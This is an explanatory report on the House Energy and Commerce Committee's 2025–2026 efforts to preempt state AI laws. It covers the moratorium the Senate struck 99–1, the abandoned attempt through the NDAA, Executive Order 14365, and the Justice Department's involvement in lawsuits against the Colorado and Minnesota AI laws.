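# The House Energy and Commerce Committee and federal preemption of state AI laws after the 99–1 Senate vote

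## What did the committee propose in 2025, and what did the 99–1 vote decide?

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce ("the committee") writes much of the federal law on telecommunications, health, energy and consumer products. In May 2025 its Republican majority approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about artificial intelligence. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill on July 1, 2025. Republicans tried again to override state AI laws through the annual defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in December 2025, and drafts followed in the House in 2026. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky chaired the committee in 2025 and 2026, and Gus Bilirakis of Florida chaired its Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade ("the subcommittee").

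Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, courts apply valid federal law where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can also expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Congress usually does this while setting rules of its own. In the AI debate, a law that sets national rules and overrides some state ones is called a federal framework. The committee's 2025 proposal was instead a moratorium, under which states would stop enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period and no federal rules would replace them. Much of the opposition was to the lack of replacement rules.

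The committee has a claim to the subject because the Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states, House rules send interstate commerce in general to Energy and Commerce, and companies sell AI products nationwide. Guthrie relied on the Commerce Clause to defend the committee's role at a Washington lunch in June 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). The subcommittee also handles consumer protection, and the committee had spent years on a national data privacy bill, which failed in the previous Congress.

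### The May 2025 moratorium

The one-sentence operative clause, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years after enactment. The last term made the clause broad because it covered software that scores or ranks people for jobs, loans or benefits. Under narrower exceptions, states could still enforce laws whose main purpose was to remove barriers to AI, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

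Under the moratorium, states could still have passed AI laws but could not have enforced them. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the laws she said it would block. They included Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, California's rules on disclosing training data, and the right to opt out of automated profiling in the privacy laws of 17 states, including Guthrie's state, Kentucky. Cantwell opposed the moratorium, and she noted that some laws on her list only might be affected, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from imitation.

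Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because they were already assembling one under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The Byrd rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy, not the budget, out of such bills. A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, so the committee placed it in the same section as $500 million for new computer systems and AI tools at the Commerce Department. Bracy, in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, relayed Guthrie's explanation that the ban would "protect the integrity of this project." The link was thin, since the money would modernize one federal department and the ban covered the laws of every state.

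The clause also raised a constitutional question that no court ever had to decide. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy that the moratorium was in tension with that principle because it blocked state rules "absent any semblance of federal regulation."

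Democrats on the committee tried to remove the moratorium and failed. In the early hours of May 14, the committee voted 29 to 24 to approve the communications part of its text, which contained the moratorium (Axios, 2025). That part also renewed for ten years the government's authority to auction radio spectrum, so even this vote was not on AI alone.

Before the bill reached the floor, Republicans revised the clause. The new wording covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce," and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would keep laws against child sexual abuse material enforceable. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to strike the moratorium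 in the House Rules Committee. On May 22 the House passed the tax and spending bill, 215–214, without a separate floor vote on the AI clause.

### The case for and against

The subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on May 21, the day before that vote. The transcript, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026), contains both sides' arguments in nearly their final form.

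In a statement read by his colleague John Joyce, Guthrie complained of a "patchwork." State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions, requirements and means of enforcement. The argument was that start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. Bilirakis said China was "close on our heels" and that long-standing consumer law already applied to AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress outright for a moratorium and pointed to the 1990s, when light federal policy let the American internet industry grow.

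Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, responded in a statement that Kim Schrier read out. He said Republicans were suspending laws already in force with no national bill ready to replace them. He also cited a bipartisan House task force's report against them. The report had recommended studying preemption and using precise definitions if Congress chose to preempt. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said about half of the states' proposed bills dealt with deepfakes, and that others required companies to tell people when AI was used on them in health care, schooling or hiring.

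Kak's point makes the figure of 1,000 somewhat less persuasive, because it counts bills, most of which never become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine that regretted the moratorium's defeat, put the number of state AI laws in force that July at nearly 100. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, shared the worry among Republicans and industry about conflicting rules. He had signed the most ambitious of these laws a year earlier, and his spokesman told Bracy that he backed a moratorium to give Congress time to write a national solution.

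Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed at the hearing that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, but she objected that a moratorium would give Congress another reason to delay acting. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, expected it to push Congress to act and called it a "hand-forcing mechanism," according to an account IAPP published in July. The text supported Trahan's view, because the moratorium would not have ended early if Congress failed to legislate. A company content with no rules would have had ten years to oppose any federal bill.

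### From ten years to five in the Senate

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to comply with the Byrd rule. His version, released on June 5, required states to pause enforcement of their AI laws if they wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which offers states $42.5 billion in federal grants for internet access. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this approach later in June.

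Tying the pause to broadband money solved the procedural problem but created a political one, because states without fast internet now had something to lose. It was unclear how much they could lose. Privacy Daily described the pause as a condition on governments receiving BEAD money, while Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, described it as a condition on additional BEAD funds. The last version of the text, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), attached the pause to $500 million in new grants. But it also let officials take back "grant funds awarded" to any state that accepted the new money and then broke the pause, and it did not expressly limit this to the new money.

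Opposition came from Republicans as well as Democrats. According to Inside Privacy, it included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states. In the Senate, The Texas Tribune (2025) counted four Republicans among the fiercest opponents: Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and Rand Paul of Kentucky, Guthrie's state.

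Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It cut the pause to five years and protected general laws, such as those on child online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. About 130 organizations wrote that this phrase could still block state child safety laws. IAPP reported that Cruz would not remove it. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day.

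### What senators voted on

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, during an all-night session of votes on amendments to the budget bill, Cruz called up the five-year compromise, blamed "outside interests" for its collapse and withdrew it, according to the Congressional Record. He then suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's rival amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn had written the amendment with Cantwell, and its only operative text was "Strike section 40012." She asked for a roll call.

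Section 40012 contained Cruz's version of the moratorium, which was tied to broadband funding and had its original ten-year term. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill. Senators did not vote on the House's direct ban, the five-year version that Cruz had withdrawn, or a federal framework. Cruz voted to remove the section. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against removing it.

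The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. By then the provision had lost its sponsor's support, and voting to keep it would have done senators some political harm at home and achieved nothing. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, voted to strike it even though he had told reporters in May, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states" (Fortune, 2025). Young, who had wanted a pause only until the end of Trump's term, also voted to strike it. Even Blackburn's objection was conditional, since she said in a statement published by Tech Policy Press that Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed preemptive federal legislation on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell welcomed the chance to work on a new federal framework but did not offer to override state law in it.

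The Senate was more closely divided over the moratorium than the 99–1 vote suggests, but Cruz probably still lacked the votes to pass it. He told the Senate that the compromise, a five-year moratorium with exceptions, "would have passed easily," which seems overstated. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats opposed the moratorium as a bloc, so four Republican defections would have defeated it. Hawley, Paul and Johnson had opposed it in June, and Inside Privacy lists Susan Collins of Maine among the senators behind the amendment to strike it. Some of these four might have accepted the compromise, but no vote on it was recorded.

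Republican leaders also had no votes to spare for it. Later that day the Senate passed the budget bill 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. State AI laws stayed in force. The episode established the fairly narrow point that a pause with no federal rules behind it could not survive in the Senate, even under a procedure that required only a simple majority.

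### How its authors explained the defeat

On June 11, Guthrie predicted that the Senate would change the term, saying it would "probably not be the full 10 years" (Mueller, 2025, *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*). He declined to set a minimum, but said he wanted enough time for Congress to pass a bipartisan bill with federal standards. He also conceded that "we didn't socialize it" enough among fellow Republicans. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, for example, had just admitted voting for the budget bill without fully taking in the AI clause, and said she would have opposed it had she known.

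Two weeks later he was less apologetic. He told a lunch audience in Washington that the moratorium had been in the package from the start and shouldn't have surprised anyone. He answered the charge that it left a vacuum by saying, "We're not going to substitute something with nothing," as Broadband Breakfast reported. He may have meant this, but the text would have blocked state laws without replacing them until Congress agreed on a standard. After the Senate vote he said Republicans would keep working on it, and "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end."

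Poor salesmanship explains Greene's surprise better than it explains the Senate vote. Blackburn had negotiated the text herself and withdrew her support over a specific phrase. The governors and attorneys general understood the proposal well enough to object to its substance.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, gave a different account at a telecommunications industry conference in February 2026. He said the moratorium had been "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to leave the committee (Route Fifty, *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says*, 2026). He said he was "shocked" when it did, "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, and not at all surprised when the Senate removed it.

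The committee's leaders acted as though the moratorium might pass, though Obernolte may have privately expected it to fail. Guthrie's staff included it in the text they published before the committee met, in a section that paired it with federal spending. Republicans voted down the attempt to remove it and then refined its wording for the floor. Obernolte himself had argued at the May hearing that Congress needed a moratorium because state legislatures, protective of their own laws, would otherwise obstruct a federal law.

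Obernolte and Guthrie agree that the pause was meant to give Congress time to pass a federal law settling what states may regulate. By 2026 Obernolte no longer wanted a pause and hoped Congress could go "straight to passing that framework," with preemption and federal rules in the same bill.

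## Why did the defense bill not carry preemption, and what did Guthrie and Bilirakis say they were drafting?

House Republican leaders and the White House, more than the committee, drove the next attempt to override state AI laws. In November 2025 they tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass. They gave up after about two weeks without publishing any text. Guthrie had said in July that he wanted a federal standard, but he released no draft in 2025. Bilirakis ended the year working on bills about children's online safety.

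### What Guthrie said after the July vote

Shortly after the 99–1 vote, Guthrie told reporters that a temporary freeze on state laws would give Congress time to pass a federal standard within two years, according to *Guthrie Vows to Revive AI Law Freeze Despite Senate Rejection* in the radio trade magazine Radio Ink. This seems to be the most specific timetable he gave that year, and it is available only as a reporter's paraphrase. According to the article, he had not made clear how or when he would bring the freeze back.

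If Congress needed two years, the ten-year term in the committee's text was five times as long as necessary. Radio Ink reported that Guthrie had already supported a shorter term, the five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn. Guthrie's complaint about conflicting state laws was of practical interest to the magazine's readers, because a broadcaster with stations in several states has to follow each state's rules. New York requires an audible disclosure in political ads that contain AI-generated material, while California, Texas and several other states require stations to identify, and possibly reject, political content that copies a person's voice without consent.

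Guthrie also said in July that the moratorium idea was not going away, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column by Cobun Zweifel-Keegan. Zweifel-Keegan could not tell whether the next version would come with federal AI rules or would again be only a stopgap. The bill the committee was drafting at the time was on data privacy. Guthrie's staff were seeking agreement among the committee's Republicans while writing it. They had also invited public comment, whereas the leaders of the previous attempt had negotiated in private.

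By October, the lobbying firm BGR Group saw the chairman's AI work mainly as energy policy. Its *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) described Guthrie as seeking "the energy and permitting changes needed to power the A.I. revolution," and credited Cruz, in the Senate, with an AI policy framework and a first bill to carry it out.

The Judiciary Committee's AI subcommittee, rather than Guthrie's committee, held a House hearing on preemption in September. According to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by a Washington law firm, the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa of California, called it "perhaps the last" before a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Thierer, who had asked Guthrie's committee for a moratorium in May, testified again and also presented narrower options, such as overriding only the state rules on the most capable models or on algorithmic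 bias.

Bilirakis seems to have said nothing in public between July and December about drafting an AI framework. His clearest statement on the subject came at the May hearing, before the Senate vote, when he said that "heavy-handed regulations" might ensure that the next great American company "never makes it," as quoted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on CMT Holds Hearing on Seizing America’s AI Opportunity*. He was arguing against strict regulation and did not specify there what a federal law should contain.

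### The attempt to use the defense bill

On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News, a Capitol Hill news outlet, that the House was "looking at" adding a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill (NDAA). *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that House and Senate leaders wanted to settle the bill before Thanksgiving, November 27, and hold final votes in early December. They could either write preemption into their agreement or consider it as a floor amendment.

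It was very late to add preemption to the defense bill. Both chambers had already passed their versions of the NDAA without it, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the plan. Negotiators mostly reconcile what the two chambers have passed, so a clause found in neither version needed the backing of the top leaders.

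President Trump endorsed preemption the next evening. He wrote on his social network that state "overregulation" was threatening AI investment and that the country needed "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." He told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump had made no direct public statement during the July fight, when Cruz had only said that he had the president's support. Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, thought the open endorsement might lead earlier Republican opponents to support preemption. Trump also said a federal standard could protect children, which had been Blackburn's main concern.

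By November 20, Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, were leading the campaign, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). These people said the provision would preempt "some state laws" and that its backers wanted to head off regulation in New York and California.

Several versions were circulating that day. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* cited multiple sources who said that one version used language mirroring California's new AI law, another followed a "limited preemption model," and all the ideas were in flux. The California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it in September.

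The two versions might have produced very different laws. A bill that applied California's rules nationally would have been a federal framework, and Democrats would have found it harder to say that it replaced state protections with nothing. Large developers might have accepted it, since Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI had said that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government." A limited preemption could have meant several things, including any of the narrower options Thierer had listed in September, and could have come without any federal rules.

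Everything known about the two versions comes from unnamed aides and other sources, so it is impossible to say how close either came to agreement. MacKenzie complained in November that nobody had released a text or even an outline of the proposal's scope and length. Two weeks later, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what the text would have been. Opponents called the proposal a "moratorium" throughout, as did some early reporting, but the descriptions given to Axios suggest that at least some of the drafts were narrower than the moratorium the Senate had rejected.

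On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. "But we're still looking at other places, because there's still an interest," he added, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). House Armed Services Committee Chairman Mike Rogers of Alabama planned to release the compromise defense bill two days later, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025).

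### Why the attempt failed

The NDAA needed 60 votes in the Senate, unlike the July budget bill. Republicans held 53 seats, so they would have needed at least seven Democrats, plus one more for every Republican who defected.

Senators, however, would have voted on the AI clause only as part of the whole defense bill. Backers of a controversial measure attach it to a must-pass bill hoping that opponents will accept it to get the rest. This works only if the opponents are less willing than the backers to see the bill fail. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" on the day of Scalise's remark and wrote, "we will block it." Three days later Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent their colleagues a letter urging them to oppose the NDAA if it contained a moratorium. Axios reported that they wrote,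 "Democrats have direct control" over the outcome.

Republican leaders were not prepared to test that threat. Everett, in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (2025), reported on December 1 that House Republican leaders wanted the clause at Trump's request, but that congressional leaders would not let it stop the defense bill from passing. This fits Scalise's explanation. In a longer version of his remarks, which the business news site PYMNTS took from The Hill, he spoke of "a bill that you have to build a separate coalition on." It is not entirely clear whether he meant the defense bill or the AI measure, but either way he was conceding that the two needed different coalitions.

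The leaders of both Armed Services committees, who had to negotiate the NDAA, were wary of including preemption, according to Axios. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, expected the question to "go up to the leadership." He also said states had to take the lead because Washington had so far been unable to produce suitable legislation.

Trump's endorsement did not win over the Republicans who had opposed the July version. Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson all welcomed the provision's removal, Fox News reported. Hawley agreed that Congress should create one national standard and suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. A spokesperson for Blackburn said she wanted federal rules to protect "children, consumers, creators, and conservatives." Johnson doubted that Congress could write a good law and said the country would be better off if it "passed a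 lot fewer laws." A bill with strict federal rules might have attracted Hawley and Blackburn, but it would not have satisfied Johnson and would probably have lost some support in the technology industry.

Even the Senate's Republican leadership was lukewarm. Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota called the idea "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights." Cruz, who had led the effort in July, told Fox News that talks were continuing, "but it is the White House that is driving." The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas, Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, opposed preemption. Duball reported that both stressed the states' role in protecting consumers while federal rules were lacking.

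Much of the written opposition came in the week of Thanksgiving. On November 25, state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*. They cited AI-assisted scams and chatbots that had engaged children in "highly inappropriate ways," and warned that preemption could stop states from responding quickly to new risks. More than 270 state lawmakers made a similar appeal. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats in Congress, announced that a supermajority of its members had voted to oppose any preemption language in the bill.

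On November 26 about 80 House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both chambers, accusing the plan's backers of "bypassing the regular committee process" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Doris Matsui of California signed first, and several Democrats on Energy and Commerce joined her, including Clarke, Schakowsky and Trahan. Their complaint was strong because preemption of state consumer laws falls within the committee's ordinary work, yet the committee had not voted on any AI preemption text since May.

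In the same letter, the Democrats cited a Gallup survey as evidence that the public rejected the moratorium. In it, 80 percent of American adults, and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. As the Democrats described it, the question did not separate state rules from federal ones, so a supporter of a single national standard could have answered the same way.

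These letters probably changed few minds, though they did show that the opposition had not weakened in five months. Many of the same groups had opposed the moratorium in June, and the Democrats who signed in November were never likely to vote for it. The lack of a public text may have hurt more, because Hawley and Blackburn were asking for particular protections and Scalise had published nothing to show whether they would get any. The most direct cause of preemption's exclusion was still that Democrats could hold up the defense bill, and Republican leaders would not take that risk.

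### The committee's part in the attempt

Press accounts of the NDAA talks do not name Guthrie or Bilirakis as the author of any of the competing texts. The committee's Republican majority had no comment when Duball asked about the revived push. In early December, The Center Square's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* listed Guthrie with Cruz among those pressing for a federal moratorium. That is consistent with what Guthrie had said in July, but it is a reporter's description and does not show whether he took part in the negotiations.

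On November 18, the day after Scalise's remark, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee met to discuss the safety of AI chatbots. Pallone objected at the meeting that there was "no reason for Congress to stop states from regulating the harms of AI," according to Miller, in *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws* (2025). He had made the same objection to the moratorium in May.

### The December 11 markup

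Bilirakis's subcommittee did advance legislation that autumn that would override state law, but it was mainly about children's online safety. On December 11 the subcommittee took up 18 bills and sent them all to the full committee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Bilirakis Announce CMT Subcommittee Markup of Online Safety Bills* (2025) presented them as measures to protect children and teens. Republicans led 11 of the bills, Democrats led three, and four were bipartisan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Panel Advances 18-Bill Kids’ Online Safety Package* (2025). Two of the bills, the AI Warnings And Resources for Education Act and the Safeguarding Adolescents From Exploitative Bots Act, dealt with AI products.

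Most of the dispute concerned two bills. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Bilirakis sponsored, would require social media platforms to adopt policies against certain harms to minors. COPPA 2.0 would update the federal law on children's online privacy and extend its protections to teenagers. Republicans advanced them on party-line votes of 13–10 and 14–10, according to IAPP's *COPPA 2.0, KOSA among 18 children's online safety bills advanced*.

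Democrats objected that both bills set a federal ceiling, which would stop states from adding stricter rules. According to Hendrix's *US House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills* (2025), Pallone said the "broad preemption language" would wipe out state privacy and product liability laws and could keep parents who had lost children from suing. Trahan complained that the package combined "weak standards" with a low federal ceiling. Her criticism of the standards had some basis. Roll Call's *House panel advances kids online safety bills* (2025) reported that Bilirakis's version covered fewer harms than the one the full committee had approved in the previous Congress and left out the duty of care, a general legal obligation on platforms to guard against those harms.

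The Kids Online Safety Act also mattered to the AI dispute because it was one of the laws Blackburn wanted passed first when she abandoned the July compromise. The House version probably would not have satisfied her, since the Senate bill she sponsors contains a duty of care. But the committee was at least working on a law she had asked for, and these bills, unlike the moratorium, included federal rules.

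Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, said Republicans were "pretending to take action to keep kids safe online" while weakening the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce many of the bills, and continuing to "entertain the idea of an AI moratorium or preemption of state AI laws." She called the Republican effort "bad faith" in her prepared statement (*Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2025) and "purely lip service" when she delivered it. She wanted Congress to drop "this preemption fad" and write a national privacy law.

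Her charge fairly described House leaders. Scalise had said nine days earlier that he was looking for another bill to carry preemption, and Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on state AI laws on the day of the markup. But she went too far in saying that the only Republican proposal freed AI companies "from all oversight." The May moratorium had exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology, and one of the texts reported in November borrowed from California's safety rules. Her narrower complaint, that Republicans had offered no federal alternative, was harder to rebut while those texts stayed private.

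No Republican answered her during the opening statements. Bilirakis asked whether anyone else wished to speak and then called up the first bill. He and Guthrie had already given their statements, and neither had mentioned AI preemption. Guthrie did promise to work toward "a bipartisan framework that provides certainty for families," but he was referring to the children's bills. Later in the session, Guthrie answered a different accusation, from Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, who said pressure from large technology companies had kept her app store bill off the agenda. He replied that her bill was mainly about competition, not child safety.

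## What did the December 2025 executive order do, and what did it still need from Congress?

Executive Order 14365 ("the December order"), which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, list the ones they considered "onerous," look for grant money to withhold, and write a proposal for Congress to override state laws. The order itself did not override any of them. Over the next year, the Justice Department joined one company's lawsuit against a state AI law and filed a brief in another, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for the list, on which much of the rest of the order depended, and still had not published it in late June. The White House released its four-page proposal to Congress on March 20, 2026.

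### What the order told officials to do

The White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has nine sections. The first objects that 50 sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. It names only one state law, Colorado's, and argues that the law's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which covers AI-assisted decisions that unlawfully disfavor people by race, sex or other protected traits, "may even force AI models to produce false results."

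The second section sets the standard for judging state laws, "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI." It does not define how much burden is too much. Sections 3 to 8 assign the work:

| Section | Task | Who was responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney General Pam Bondi | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | March 11, 2026 |
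| 5(a) | Issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for some BEAD broadband money | Lutnick, through Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | Review other discretionary grants for similar conditions | All departments and agencies | None |
| 6 | Open a proceeding on a federal AI disclosure standard that would preempt state ones | Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list |
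| 7 | Issue a policy statement on when federal consumer law preempts state AI laws | FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Prepare a legislative recommendation | White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios | None |

The plan depended largely on the Commerce list. The broadband notice had to base states' ineligibility on it, and the FCC's 90-day period did not start until Commerce published it. The task force could draw on the list but did not have to wait for it.

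*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, found the signed order virtually identical in substance to a draft that leaked in November, when House leaders were still trying to put preemption in the defense bill. The draft had criticized California's SB 53 as well as Colorado's law, dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, and blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy." The signed order kept only the criticism of Colorado's law. Bullock thought the deletion made it "merely probable," rather than "virtually certain," that the administration would target SB 53.

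The signed order also mentions child safety, which the draft did not, and requires agencies to consult Sacks as they review their grants.

### Why an order cannot void a state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders. An executive order instructs the federal executive branch, which does not include state governments. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but Bullock notes that they generally need authority from Congress to do so.

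The order's first section says the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. The law firm Baker Botts explained in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that the Commerce Department's list would have had no legal force over the state laws on it. State laws already in effect would stay enforceable until a court blocked them. The administration therefore had to show that a state AI law already violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or else make the law expensive for the state to keep.

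### The task force and the constitutional arguments

The Justice Department set up the task force on January 9, a day early. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the department was the only agency to meet its deadline.

The order suggested that the task force argue that state AI laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce." This argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down some state laws that burden interstate trade even when Congress hasn't legislated on the subject. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Bullock reads it to mean that a state law generally survives unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses, and supporters of the argument mostly concede that state AI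 laws don't do this.

They rely instead on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a neutral law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI, is unlikely to make anyone much safer. But a judge who accepted this argument would be overruling New York's legislature on a policy question, which the Court warned against in *Ross*.

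The administration argues in the order that some states are regulating beyond their borders. The *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from the R Street Institute, the pro-preemption think tank where Adam Thierer works, argues that companies generally cannot build 50 versions of one model, so strict rules in California or New York can become national rules. That is a good reason for Congress to use its power over interstate commerce, but a much weaker reason for a court to void a state law when Congress has not acted.

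A First Amendment challenge would better fit laws that make AI companies publish information. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The main objection to such a challenge is that governments routinely require businesses to disclose facts, and the Supreme Court has allowed many of these rules since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

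xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a broader speech argument when it sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. It contended that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). On that view, a state that tells a developer how to change a model is regulating speech. Colorado's law, however, applied to systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, schooling and health care, and a state can regulate those decisions whether a person or a program makes them.

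### Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department moved to join xAI's case on April 24. It based its claim on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and did not lead with either of the two arguments above. According to the Justice Department (2026), Colorado was unlawfully requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex, while exempting discrimination meant to increase "diversity." The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) that the department's complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce.

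The equal protection theory might work against other states' rules on algorithmic discrimination, but it does not obviously apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act or laws on deepfakes.

This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and three days later the court blocked enforcement fully. The WLF commentary counts this as the task force's first win. That may be generous, because the state had already agreed to stop, so the court's order reveals little about whether the constitutional claim would have succeeded. The department's announcement quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the task force. The department did not immediately answer when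 a reporter asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Colorado's legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but Governor Polis had criticized the law from the day he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once.

The second case went less well for xAI. Minnesota had banned the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, known as "nudification," with almost no opposition in its legislature. xAI sued on July 29, three days before the ban took effect. In August the Justice Department cited the December order in a statement of interest, which lets the government give its opinion without joining a case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes the department's objection that Minnesota's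 definition of an "intimate part" is broader than the one in federal law and would cover a fake image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool." The department also warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security.

The shirtless man is an effective example, but a state law can usually go further than a federal one if people can obey both and Congress has not reserved the subject for itself. By August 20, a judge had denied xAI's request to block the ban, according to an NBC News report linked by Raw Story. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss the suit.

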